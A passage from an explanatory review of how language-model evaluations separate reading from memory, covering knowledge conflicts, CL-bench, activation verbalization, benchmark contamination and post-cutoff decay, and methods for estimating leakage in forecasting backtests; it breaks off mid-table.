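Filtering the training questions with this check improved results modestly. A model trained on 3,000 questions that passed scored 19.2% on a test of learning from documents, compared with 17.8% for one trained on 3,000 unfiltered questions.

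Altered documents can contradict what the model learned in training, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. A model may treat the altered "45 days" as an error and answer "30", so the test partly measures whether the model favors the document over its training.

How far it does so depends on how the false information is presented. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) compared a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong capital of a country, with a coherent paragraph of invented evidence for the same claim. Small models almost always accepted the claim when the whole paragraph supported it. An evaluator who changes one number should therefore also change everything that depends on it, because inconsistencies may make the model less likely to rely on the text.

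For now, evaluators have to judge from a model's answers whether it is using its memory or the document, because they cannot reliably see this inside the model. Earlier researchers divided a transformer's attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, into "memory heads" and "context heads", but Li, Chen and Tong found that the division does not hold. In Gemma 2B, switching off one head raised the probability of the document's answer by 0.13 when a single sentence made the false claim, but lowered it by 0.17 when a coherent paragraph did. Of the four heads with the largest effect in the single-sentence case, two had the opposite effect in the paragraph case.

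### Invented documents and CL-bench

Inventing the whole document avoids most conflicts. CL-bench (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) contains 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. One context describes the legal system of a fictional country, and the model has to decide cases under it. The experts who wrote the test invented some contexts, altered real material for others, and took the rest from very recent or specialised sources. They spent about 20 hours on average on each context and its tasks.

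The ten models in the original study solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. In a closed-book control, the rate was below 1%. If that figure holds for GPT-5.1, the bound implies that it solved at least 22.7% of the tasks only with the context.

Scores have risen since, though not by much.

| Model | Source of the score | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | Dou and colleagues | 23.7% |
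| GPT-5.1 | *From Context to Skills* | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with generated skills | *From Context to Skills* | 25.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | Wu and colleagues | 27.0% |
| Hy4-preview | Wu and colleagues | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.1 with a rule-extraction procedure | Zhong and colleagues | 28.1% |

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) reported the highest score in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*. In October, *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) still listed it as the best reported result. The top three scores are too close together to rank, because small changes in the set-up can shift a score by as much as the gaps between them. For example, *From Context to Skills* (2026) measured GPT-5.1 itself at 2.6 points below the original figure. None of the scores is for a model from the GPT-6 or Claude Fable series, which may do considerably better.

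A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every one of its requirements, which average 16.6 per task, so failing about three tasks in four does not mean that these models misread three documents in four. In Zhong and colleagues' own baseline run, GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. It missed exactly one requirement in 281 tasks, and about three-quarters of those missed requirements concerned a local rule, such as a prescribed label or order, rather than a fact.

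To address these misses, their procedure has the model list the rules that the context imposes on an answer, write a draft, check the draft against the list and fix it. Twelve other methods, several of which help a model find relevant passages, improved the score by less than a point over the baseline or made it worse.

The strict scoring also weakens the closed-book control, because a model could score near zero on whole tasks and still have a good deal of partial knowledge. If it could meet 70% of the requirements without the context, each independently of the others, it would meet all 16.6 requirements of an average task only 0.3% of the time. The share it could meet while scoring that low is probably below 70%, because requirements are not independent. If they were, a model that met 76% of them would solve about 1% of tasks, not the observed 22.6%. A control that counts individual requirements,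 as Wu and colleagues' does, would be more informative.

Models could answer some CL-bench tasks from memory, because much of its material comes from public documents. In an unofficial audit, Wu and colleagues classed 277 of the 500 contexts as unaltered public documents and 184 as fictional. But their baseline, the small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, showed no obvious benefit from memory. Before any further training, it solved 9.0% of the tasks based on public documents, altered or not, and 17.5% of the others. The public-document tasks may be harder, which could hide some benefit from memory.

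Once invented documents are public, an evaluator has to compare their publication date with the model's knowledge cutoff. The CL-bench data is public, so a model trained after February 2026 may have seen the fictional country's laws, the tasks and the grading requirements.

### Models that describe other models

The same confusion between reading and recall arises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. As a model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In activation verbalization, researchers feed the activations of one model, the target, into a second model, the verbalizer, and ask it to describe them in words. If the activations come from a sentence about Alice and the verbalizer names the country she comes from, it may have read the country from the activations, or it may have read only her name and recalled the country from its own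 knowledge.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this first with a version of the closed-book control. They used six sets of factual questions from earlier work, such as which currency a country uses. The target and verbalizer started as copies of the same model, and the verbalizer received either the target's activations or only the text the target had processed.

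| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patchscopes (activation of one token) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LIT (activations of all tokens, trained verbalizer) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

In the bound, *c* is the text-only score and *o* is the score with activations. Since *o* is no higher than *c*, these questions do not show that the activations gave the verbalizer any information that the text did not. They do not rule this out either, because *q* could still be above zero.

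A second experiment gives stronger evidence because it uses facts that were absent from the verbalizers' training data. Li and colleagues invented people, gave them names and attributes such as a home country and a favourite food, and trained the target on their biographies. The target learned the facts, but the verbalizers got none of them right.

When the invented people had realistic names and attributes that matched those names, LIT gave the right country 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people before training the target model. LIT's answers fitted the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned, so LIT was mostly guessing from the names.

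They also did the reverse, training only the verbalizer on facts about invented people. A faithful description of the target's activations would have contained none of these facts, but LIT gave the "right" attribute 12% to 45% of the time and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. Luck explains some of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes gets several attempts, but it is unlikely to explain LIT's 45%, because LIT gives only one answer.

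For future tests, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues suggest using facts that only the target model has learned, either because researchers trained it on them or because its cutoff is later than the verbalizer's. For example, Llama 3.1 has a reported cutoff of December 2023, and Gemma 4 has one of January 2025. Researchers could give Gemma 4's activations to a verbalizer based on Llama 3.1 and ask it about events from late 2024. If the text given to Gemma mentions an event but not its outcome, and the verbalizer gives the correct outcome more often than it would by guessing, the information must have come from Gemma.

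Models with different cutoffs are usually different models, so their activations don't match. When Li and colleagues gave Llama's activations to a Ministral verbalizer, LIT's accuracy was between 0% and 20% on the six sets of questions. A low score on late-2024 events could therefore come from a failed translation between the models rather than missing knowledge. The evaluator would need a second set of questions, on facts stated in the text, to check that the verbalizer can read the other model's activations at all.

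Newer methods are better at using one model to decode another's activations. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to reconstruct the original text from an activation without seeing any question, and a separate model to answer questions from the reconstruction alone. With a small Qwen3 model decoding Llama 3.1's activations, the method scored 0.62 on a mixture of general and detailed questions. The best earlier method scored 0.49, even with Llama decoding its own activations.

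The split makes errors easier to trace, since anyone can compare the reconstruction with the original, but the decoder can still use its own knowledge. Zhao and colleagues use the example of a sentence about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, which took place on 9 March 2002. A decoder that recovers only the event's name might fill in the date from memory, and the reconstruction would look perfect. Their main test texts come from existing collections, including Wikipedia and a set of news articles published in 2015, so the decoder may have seen many of them in training. Running the same test on articles published after the decoder's cutoff would show how much of the score depends on memory of those texts and events.

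## What a drop in scores after the cutoff shows

To find out whether a test has leaked, researchers also compare a model's scores on the test questions that appeared before its cutoff and those that appeared after. They call a drop in scores on the newer questions post-cutoff decay, and usually conclude from it that the model had memorised some of the older ones.

The formula for a contaminated score shows what this conclusion assumes. Suppose that a model can honestly solve a share *a*₁ of the older questions and *a*₂ of the newer ones. A share *c* of the older questions is contaminated, and the model gets those right with probability *m*. It then scores (1 − *c*)*a*₁ + *cm* on the older questions and *a*₂ on the newer ones, so

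fall = *c*(*m* − *a*₁) + (*a*₁ − *a*₂).

Memorization accounts for *c*(*m* − *a*₁) of the drop. The rest, *a*₁ − *a*₂, is a change in performance without memorization, for instance because the newer questions are harder. Attributing the whole drop to contamination assumes that *a*₁ and *a*₂ are equal.

### GPT-4 and the programming contests

In *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on nearly 5,000 problems from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. The model's scores fell sharply on problems released after its cutoff of September 2021.

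| Difficulty rating | Solved, problems up to September 2021 | Solved, problems from October 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy (800 to 1100) | 81.4% | 11.7% |
| Medium (1200 to 1600) | 43.7% | 0% |
| Difficult (1700 to 2400) | 11.4% | 0% |

Harder problems are a poor explanation for falls this large. Codeforces rates a problem by how well contestants did on it, so a harder problem would normally have received a higher rating and appeared in a different row of the table. After the cutoff, GPT-4 did about as well on easy problems as it had on difficult ones before. Even with five tries per problem, it solved only 3% of the newer medium problems at least once, compared with 69% of the older ones. If it always solved problems it had memorised, and its ability to solve others was the same before and after the cutoff, it must have memorised 79% of the older easy problems.

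Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, looked for a more direct link between GPT-4's scores and its exposure to the problems. If GPT-4 had memorised solutions, it should have done best on the problems that people had copied most often. So they counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub, and compared this count with the share of test cases that GPT-4's program passed, allowing for the problem's difficulty. Their Codeforces collection had 6,738 problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it.

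For the older problems, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a problem's GitHub mentions raised GPT-4's odds of passing a test case by 4.5% (95% confidence interval 3.9% to 5.1%). For the newer ones, it made no difference (−1.4% to 1.4%). The effect was small even before the cutoff, raising a 50% chance to 51.1%. Its disappearance is more informative than its size, because if people had just copied the clearer or more approachable problems more often, those problems should have stayed easier for the model after the cutoff too.

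The evidence is weaker for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the effect was 2.5% before the cutoff and 1.4% after it, with overlapping intervals. The intervals are probably too narrow for both models, because the analysis counts every test case as a separate trial even though a program tends to pass or fail many of them together. Two other checks did not fit the memorisation explanation. The models were no better at recalling a problem's title from its number when the problem was mentioned often on GitHub, and they were worse at recalling the tags that Codeforces attaches to it.

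Roberts and colleagues also used Project Euler, a site with hard mathematical puzzles whose answer is usually a single number. People normally write a program to find the number, but the models had to state it directly. A step on the GitHub scale raised GPT-4's odds of answering correctly by 47.8%, and neither model solved any of the 73 puzzles from after the cutoff. This is perhaps the most convincing case of recall, because a number is easy to memorise and these puzzles are very hard to solve without a computer.

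Roberts and colleagues concede that something else about the problems may have changed around the cutoff. In their data, for example, the typical example input in a Codeforces problem grew from 18 characters before September 2021 to 38 afterwards. Longer inputs may be harder for a model to follow, but this increase is hardly enough to explain a fall from 81% to 12%.

Failure on new problems was a weakness of GPT-4's generation, not of language models in general. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, on Codeforces contests held after its training data ended. It reached a rating of 1673, better than 89% of competitors, while GPT-4o reached 808, better than 11%.

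Contamination is harder to detect from a drop in scores when the model is better, because it could have solved most of the memorised problems anyway. Suppose a model has memorised 79% of the older problems. If it could solve only 11% of problems without memorising them, its score falls by 0.79 × (1 − 0.11), or about 70 points, on the newer ones. If it could solve 95%, the fall is 0.79 × (1 − 0.95), or about 4 points, although it has seen just as much of the test.

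### LiveCodeBench

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) built a coding test, *LiveCodeBench*, around this kind of comparison. It contains 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, with 267 from the website AtCoder, 235 from LeetCode and 9 from Codeforces. Each problem carries the date of its contest, so an evaluator can score a model on any part of that period. The model writes ten programs for each problem, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all the tests for that problem, 17 on average.

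DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model, released in September 2023, did far worse on LeetCode problems published after August of that year. The base version already showed this drop. It solved about 60% of the problems from May and almost none from September, so the older problems were presumably in the pretraining data. GPT-4o's scores fell on problems from November 2023 onwards, close to its cutoff. Codestral, a coding model from the French company Mistral, solved 36.5% of problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones.

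This is better evidence than a fall in one model's scores, because different models' scores fell at different dates on the same problems. If LeetCode had become harder in September, other models' scores should have fallen then too. GPT-4 Turbo's cutoff was April 2023, before the first problem in the collection, so it could not have memorized any of the problems, and its scores showed no drastic change. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) later used comparisons between models to confirm the fall at GPT-4o's cutoff.

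The drops also occurred mainly on LeetCode. Scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly steady for all the models, except possibly in May and June 2023. One would expect this if a developer had collected LeetCode problems and solutions but little from AtCoder. DeepSeek's researchers had noticed that their models did better on the LeetCode contests of July and August, and acknowledged that contamination was possible.

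It is risky to infer from the lack of a drop that a model was not trained on problems from before its cutoff. Anthropic's Claude 3 models had a cutoff of August 2023, so their training data could have included four months of these problems, yet their scores did not fall noticeably afterwards. Perhaps Anthropic had not collected the problems, or the models were trained on them without memorising the solutions.

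### Falls and rises with other causes

Contest problems can become harder for models without becoming much harder for people. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a test based on more demanding contests, reports that the ratings of three models dropped sharply in the most recent rounds. OpenAI's o4-mini-high fell from above 2300 to about 1900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell nearly 600 points to about 1400. The rating of o3-mini also fell, although its reported cutoff is 15 months earlier than Gemini's. One possible explanation is that the organisers had started to choose problems that exploit the models' weaknesses, to stop contestants from using them to cheat. An evaluator who looked at only one of these models might have mistaken the drop for a sign of contamination.

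Newer material can also be easier. Cao, Zhang and Cheung (2024), in *Concerned with Data Contamination?*, sampled 384 Python functions from each year from 2018 to 2023 and had models complete them. The models sometimes did better on code written after their cutoff, possibly because programmers had begun to use AI assistants, whose code may be easier for other models to predict. A change like this makes *a*₂ larger than *a*₁ and can cancel out a benefit from memory.

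### *Test of Time*

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) challenge the method most directly in *Test of Time*, where they argue that whether scores decay after the cutoff depends heavily on how the questions are written. They started with 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on the preprint site arXiv from May 2023 to June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from some of these papers into questions that have a single answer and take more than five steps to solve. After automatic filtering, people checked the remaining 1,690 questions and removed 47, which left 1,643 from 1,098 papers.

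Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, answered them without web search. Their reported cutoffs ranged from October 2023 to January 2025. Accuracy was on average 2.19 percentage points higher on papers from after the cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78), even though arXiv papers are common in training data, which might be expected to help the models with earlier papers.

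In physics, all eight models improved, by 3.6 points on average. In mathematics, two models got worse, and the average rise was only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. The interval around the overall average is probably too narrow, because it treats the 16 results (eight models in two subjects) as independent, although all the models answered the same questions. Zhang and colleagues can't fully explain the rise, but suggest that arXiv may now contain more trivial papers, which lead to easier questions. If so, the easier questions could be masking a decay in scores.

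They then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the same kind of source by removing five meaningful terms from each paper's abstract and asking the models to supply them. They did this with 400 of their own papers and with the papers behind RealMath, an earlier test of research-level mathematics. This time, scores mostly fell after the cutoff.

| Questions | Models | Change after the cutoff, in points |
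| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-step questions from physics papers | 8 | +0.4 to +5.9 |
| Multi-step questions from mathematics papers | 8 | −5.2 to +4.1 |
| Blanks in 400 abstracts | 3 | −2.3 to −0.7 |
| Blanks in RealMath abstracts | 3 | −5.3 to −3.5 |
| Wikipedia events, original wording | 3 | −7.6 to −1.0 |
| Wikipedia events, reworded | 3 | −5.0 to +2.8 |

The drops on the 400 abstracts are too small to prove much. With about 2,000 blanks divided between two periods, the standard error of the difference is roughly two points. The RealMath results are more persuasive. All three models dropped by at least 3.5 points when another model judged the answers, and two automatic measures of word overlap also fell. But different models answered the two sets, so the comparison is not exact.

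Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems, changing the story, the names and the values in the test cases but keeping the method needed to solve them. For example, a problem about finding two numbers in an array that add up to a target becomes one about finding two weights with a given combined total. Scores had fallen after the cutoff on the original problems, but there was no clear fall on the rewritten ones.

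The tests covered GPT-4o and GPT-4. The result for GPT-4o matters more because the original GPT-4 had a cutoff long before the first of these problems and so could not have memorised any of them in pretraining.

Rewording had a weaker effect on multiple-choice questions about events listed on Wikipedia, where GPT-4o-mini's drop in score shrank only from 7.6 to 5.0 points. This makes sense because a model that has never read about an event usually can't work out what happened, however the question is phrased. A drop on factual questions may therefore reflect which events the training data covers. A model can work out the answer to a programming problem it hasn't seen, so a drop there is more likely to mean that it had been relying on memory.

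### Tracing an answer to its source

Zhang and colleagues also examined whether a model's answers could be traced to particular training documents. They used influence functions, which estimate how much more probable an answer would be if one document had counted slightly more in training. Roughly, the method compares the small change to the model's weights that training on the document would cause with the small change that would make the answer more probable. The better the two match, the more influence the document has.

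They used OLMo 2 7B for this because its training data is public. They picked 40 arXiv papers from that data and wrote one question of each kind about every paper. Then they ranked a sample of 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by their influence on each answer.

| The source paper ranked | Fill-in-the-blank | Written by a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 77.5% | 17.5% |
| In the top three | 100% | 25.0% |

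When another model wrote new questions about the papers, the source paper still ranked first in 7 of 40 cases (17.5%), far more often than the roughly 1 in 10,000 expected by chance. The new questions therefore weakened the link to the source but did not remove it, although Zhang and colleagues take the result as confirmation that the model can no longer recognise the source.

The high figures for fill-in-the-blank questions also call for caution, because such a question repeats most of the abstract and would probably point to its source even if the model had not memorised the missing words. All 40 papers were in the training data, so the analysis can't show how much training on them improved the answers.

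### What rewriting removes

A before-and-after comparison of scores can detect exposure to test problems only if that exposure raised the scores. If GPT-4o had kept its whole advantage on the older LiveCodeBench problems after they were rewritten, it would still have scored higher on them than on the newer ones. GPT-4 Turbo's steady scores suggest that the older and newer problems were about equally hard. The simplest explanation is therefore that rewriting removed much of the benefit of memorisation, even though the model had still seen the original problems. Zhang and Stadie interpret the result in a similar way.

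A flaw in the rewriting could produce the same result. If o4-mini garbled some problems or their test values so that no correct program could pass, scores would drop in both periods and the gap between the periods would shrink.

The missing decay is encouraging for someone who wants a fair score, but it doesn't show whether a developer trained on the test. Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that they do not take the absence of decay to mean there was no contamination.

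How much a model still benefits from having seen a problem in training, once the problem is changed, depends on what it learned. It may have memorised the exact text of a solution, or it may have learned the idea behind it, which still works when the problem is worded differently. Superficial changes may reduce the benefit very little. When Cao and colleagues restructured code without changing what it did, for example by swapping one type of loop for another, the models sometimes did better than on the original. Renaming the variables had more effect.

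Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much a model still benefits from training on test questions when they are reworded. They trained a model on reworded questions and then tested it on the originals. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, training on exact copies raised scores on the copied questions by 17 points, and training on reworded versions raised them by 9, about half as much.

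Another result from Angulo and colleagues is a more serious problem for before-and-after comparisons. They trained the open model Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, and its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, with little difference between training on exact copies and on reworded versions. If the half used for training had been the questions from before a cutoff and the other half the questions from after it, the scores would have shown no drop, even though training on the test had raised both by about 20 points. They call this kind of exposure to many similar items distributional contamination.

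This kind of exposure is common. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one equivalent problem in Olmo 3's training data for 76% of the Codeforces questions they checked and for every MBPP question. They searched all of the post-training data but only 1% of the pretraining data, so the true figure for Codeforces is probably higher. Even when combined, standard filters that look for matching text removed only 11% of these equivalents for Codeforces and less than 1% for MBPP.

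To keep ideas from the old tasks from helping a model, an evaluator can change the solution as well as the wording. MaxxBench does this with 89 software tasks from an existing test, altering the requirements or the starting code and updating the checks to match. A change can be as small as requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that the share of successful attempts fell from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and from 83.8% to 68.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A memorised solution to the old task would fail the new checks, so memory no longer helps and may mislead the model. But an unusual requirement can make a task harder for any model. To find out how much of the 13-to-16-point drop is due to memory, the evaluator would also have to test a model too old to have seen the original tasks.

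## Measuring how much memorised outcomes raise a score

A drop in scores after the cutoff can come partly from memory and partly from other causes, so an evaluator who wants to correct a score has to know how much of the drop comes from memory. Researchers have studied this most closely in forecasting tests. The cleanest test is to ask a model about the future and wait for the outcome, but this can take months or years, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out. Many researchers therefore use backtests, in which they ask the model to predict, as of a past date, an event whose outcome they already know.

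Backtests are prone to temporal contamination, which forecasting researchers call temporal leakage. A model that learned the outcome in training can make a forecast that *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) calls "accurate but illegitimate".

### The Brier score and ForecastBench

Forecasters give probabilities, so a grade has to distinguish a forecast of 70% from one of 95%. The usual choice is the Brier score, which G. W. Brier introduced in 1950 in the *Monthly Weather Review*. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared distance between the forecast *P* and the outcome *Y*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

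Brier score = (*P* − *Y*)².

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the event's true probability is *p*, a forecast of *P* scores *p*(1 − *p*) + (*P* − *p*)² on average. This is lowest when *P* equals *p*, so exaggerating a forecast makes the average score worse.

Zhang and Stadie took their questions from ForecastBench, a live test that avoids leakage. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions, none of which has a known answer when a model submits its forecast. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and a program generates others from databases.

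The test also compares models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The best models are now about as accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The objection in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* is that all the human forecasts come from a single round in 2024, so the comparison with today's models relies on extrapolation. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions.)

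Once a ForecastBench question has resolved, researchers can reuse it as a backtest for newer models. Zhang and Stadie collected 1,646 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets that resolved between July 2024 and July 2026. Each comes with the crowd's forecast *C*, frozen before the outcome was known. To allow for difficulty, they scored a model by how far it beat the crowd:

*s* = (*C* − *Y*)² − (*P* − *Y*)².

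If the crowd says 60%, the model says 70% and the event happens, *s* is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07.

### Clean questions that fail the check

Zhang and Stadie first ran the usual before-and-after comparison on questions whose outcomes the models should not have been able to remember. Each of five leading models answered, without search, only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its reported cutoff, so there was no leakage to detect. They then split each model's questions at the median date and compared the two halves.

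GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 nevertheless did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. Only MiniMax-M3 passed, with a difference of 0.017. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier Forecasting Research Institute report on ForecastBench, found that models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, a gap of 0.05 equals about three years of progress.

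Zhang and Stadie attribute the gaps to a recency effect, in which performance changes with distance from the cutoff even without memorised outcomes. Training data that ends in January can include the candidates and early polls for a March election, but by the following winter much of its political information is out of date. MiniMax-M3 has the latest cutoff of the five models, so its questions cover only March to July 2026, and its training data had little time to go out of date. Over those same months, the gaps for all five models shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. This comparison can't prove that recency is the cause, because a gradual change in the questions would also have less effect over a shorter period.

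Zhang and Stadie also take the shrinking gaps as a sign that the reported cutoffs cover all the training data. That doesn't follow, because the shared period starts on 2 March 2026, and gaps in that period can reveal only training data from after that date. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.5* gives a cutoff of 1 December 2025. But according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), the training data includes "some data collected no later than February 2026", although OpenAI's own web crawl ended in December. GPT-5.5's supposedly clean questions begin on 31 December, so its training data may include some of the January and February outcomes. Its gap of 0.061, the largest of the five, is therefore doubtful evidence of a recency effect. The other three gaps also depend on reported cutoffs, but there is no comparable sign that those are too early.

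### Why scores alone cannot separate memory from recency

A backtest score combines skill, which the evaluator wants to measure, with recency and leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that nobody can separate the three using only the forecasts, outcomes and dates.

Let *r*(*g*) be a model's average Brier score on questions that resolve *g* days after its cutoff, with negative *g* for earlier questions. Let *r*₀(*g*) be its honest score, the one it would get from legitimate information alone. After the cutoff the two are equal, because the model can't have seen the outcome. Before the cutoff,

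*r*(*g*) = *r*₀(*g*) − *L*(*g*), with *L*(*g*) ≥ 0,

where *L* is the reduction in error due to leakage. The recency effect is whatever change there is in *r*₀ as *g* changes, and the proof puts no limit on its shape. The quantity of interest is the inflation *B*, the average of *L* over the questions from before the cutoff.

The evaluator sees *r* but not *r*₀. If *r̄* is the average score on the older questions, the theorem says that the same data fit every inflation in the range

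0 ≤ *B* ≤ 1 − *r̄*.

To prove it, suppose that the honest score before the cutoff was *r* + *t*(1 − *r*), where *t* is any number from 0 to 1. This score is possible because it always lies between *r* and 1, the worst possible Brier score. It implies an inflation of *t*(1 − *r̄*), which takes every value in the range as *t* goes from 0 to 1, while the model's actual forecasts stay the same.

With an average score of 0.12, for example, the inflation could be anything from 0 to 0.88. The top of that range is absurd, since it would mean that without memorisation the model gave the wrong answer 100% probability every time. Even if its score without memorisation could be no worse than 0.25, the score from always answering 50%, the inflation could still be as high as 0.13. Adding more questions makes the estimate of *r̄* more precise but doesn't narrow the range.

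The theorem also confirms that leakage may have helped a model even if its scores don't get worse on newer questions. If it scores 0.12 in both periods, leakage may have improved its score on the older questions from 0.17 to 0.12.

### What half a memory is worth

To see which questions leakage affects most, Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information moves a forecast part of the way from its honest value *P*₀ to the outcome:

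*P* = (1 − *w*)*P*₀ + *wY*.

The weight *w* is 0 if the model uses no leaked information and 1 if it simply gives the outcome. Subtracting *Y* from both sides gives *P* − *Y* = (1 − *w*)(*P*₀ − *Y*), so the remaining distance to the outcome is 1 − *w* times the honest distance. The Brier score squares this distance. If the honest score is *b*₀ = (*P*₀ − *Y*)², the actual score is (1 − *w*)²*b*₀, and leakage has reduced the error by

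*b*₀ − (1 − *w*)²*b*₀ = *b*₀*w*(2 − *w*).

Suppose a model would forecast 0.4 without the leak, the event happens, and the model uses half of the leaked signal (*w* = 0.5). Its forecast moves halfway from 0.4 to 1, which is 0.7. The squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.09, a reduction of 0.27, or 75% of the reduction perfect memory would give. With *w* = 0.3 the model gets 51% of that reduction, and with *w* = 0.1 it gets 19%, although its forecast moves only from 0.40 to 0.46.

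Remembering the outcome improves the score much less on an easy question. If a model would forecast 0.9 without remembering the outcome, and the event happens, its squared error is only 0.01, so perfect memory can't reduce the error by more than that. The inflation is therefore concentrated on surprising outcomes that the training data covered well, and two tests with the same share of leaked questions can have very different inflation.

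Partial memory brings a disproportionately large gain because the error is squared, so this effect does not apply to tests that count correct answers. If a model solves a programming problem without memorisation with probability *p*₀ and reproduces a memorised solution with probability *w*, its success rate rises by *w*(1 − *p*₀), so halving *w* halves the gain. The formula also assumes that leaked information always helps, but if a model had absorbed confident, mistaken press predictions, its forecasts would move away from the true outcome.

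### Two estimators

To estimate the inflation, an evaluator needs some reference for the model's honest performance. Regression discontinuity uses the cutoff itself. Knowledge goes stale gradually, so honest error should change smoothly over time, whereas memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. A sudden rise in error at that point therefore measures the leakage just before it:

*J* = *r*(just after the cutoff) − *r*(just before the cutoff).

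Suppose a model's error rises gradually from 0.10 on questions from a year before the cutoff to 0.12 on those just before it, jumps to 0.17 at the cutoff, and rises gradually to 0.19 over the following year. The average error is 0.11 for the year before the cutoff and 0.18 for the year after, a difference of 0.07. The jump accounts for only 0.05 of that difference, and gradual change accounts for the other 0.02.

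The method requires an accurate cutoff date, and the jump can understate the leakage. Little training text covers events from the last days before the cutoff, so the model may not have learned their outcomes. Polls may have made the result of an election just after the cutoff nearly certain, so the model can predict it without having seen it. The jump also measures leakage only near the cutoff. To extend the estimate to all the older questions, the evaluator has to assume a particular curve for the model's error without memorised outcomes and project it backwards.

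Difference-in-differences instead compares the model with a control, a second model whose training ended before any of the questions resolved. The control may be better or worse overall, but its honest performance has to change over time by the same amount. Then

*B* = (rise in the model's error) − (rise in the control's error).

If the control's error rises from 0.16 to 0.18 while the first model's rises from 0.11 to 0.18, the inflation is 0.07 − 0.02 = 0.05. The adjusted score on the older questions is 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.16.

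Nobody can check this assumption fully, because nobody knows how the model would have scored on the older questions without memorised outcomes. The main danger is a control model too weak to benefit from recent knowledge. Its score might not change at all, and the whole 0.07 would then count as leakage. If the control benefits more than the tested model, the calculation hides leakage. Evaluators can test whether the two models' scores move in parallel on questions whose outcomes were in neither model's training data. They can also repeat the calculation at dates where neither model has a cutoff, which should give a result near zero.

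### Why paraphrases only detect leakage

Zhang and Stadie also tried asking each question in several wordings and averaging the forecasts. A model that partly remembers outcomes is too cautious in a recognisable way. Take questions on which the honest forecast is 50%. With *w* = 0.5, the model says 75% whenever the answer is yes and 25% whenever it is no, so everything it calls 75% likely actually happens. The forecast *P* and the remaining error *Y* − *P* then rise and fall together, and if the honest forecasts match the crowd's and are well calibrated, their covariance is

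*w*(1 − *w*) × the average of *C*(1 − *C*).

The covariance is zero when *w* is 0 and when *w* is 1, since a model that gives the exact outcome has no remaining error. It is the same for a weight of 0.2 as for 0.8. It can therefore show that a model partly remembers outcomes, but not how much this affects the score, and it can't detect complete memory.

Language models also tend to be overconfident, which pushes the covariance below zero unless the evaluator first recalibrates the forecasts on clean questions. When Zhang and Stadie recalibrated real forecasts by Qwen3.5, the result was significant with one calibration method but not with another, so they do not rely on the covariance.

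### Leakage planted on purpose

Zhang and Stadie tested the estimators on a case where the correct result was known, because they had introduced the leakage themselves. They trained two copies of an open Qwen3.5 model on about 95 million tokens of mostly encyclopedic text. The text included news-style documents about forecasting questions that had resolved before an artificial cutoff of April 2026. One copy's documents stated the outcomes, while the other copy received matching documents that left them out, so that both gained the same background knowledge.

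The experiment used 988 questions, leaving out those the original model already answered confidently and correctly. Each question was randomly assigned 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents. The inflation is the difference in Brier score between the two copies of the model.

| Documents per question | Inflation | Estimated *w* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.003 | — |
| 1 | About 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 16 | About 0.04 | 0.33 |
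| 64 | 0.063 | 0.42 |

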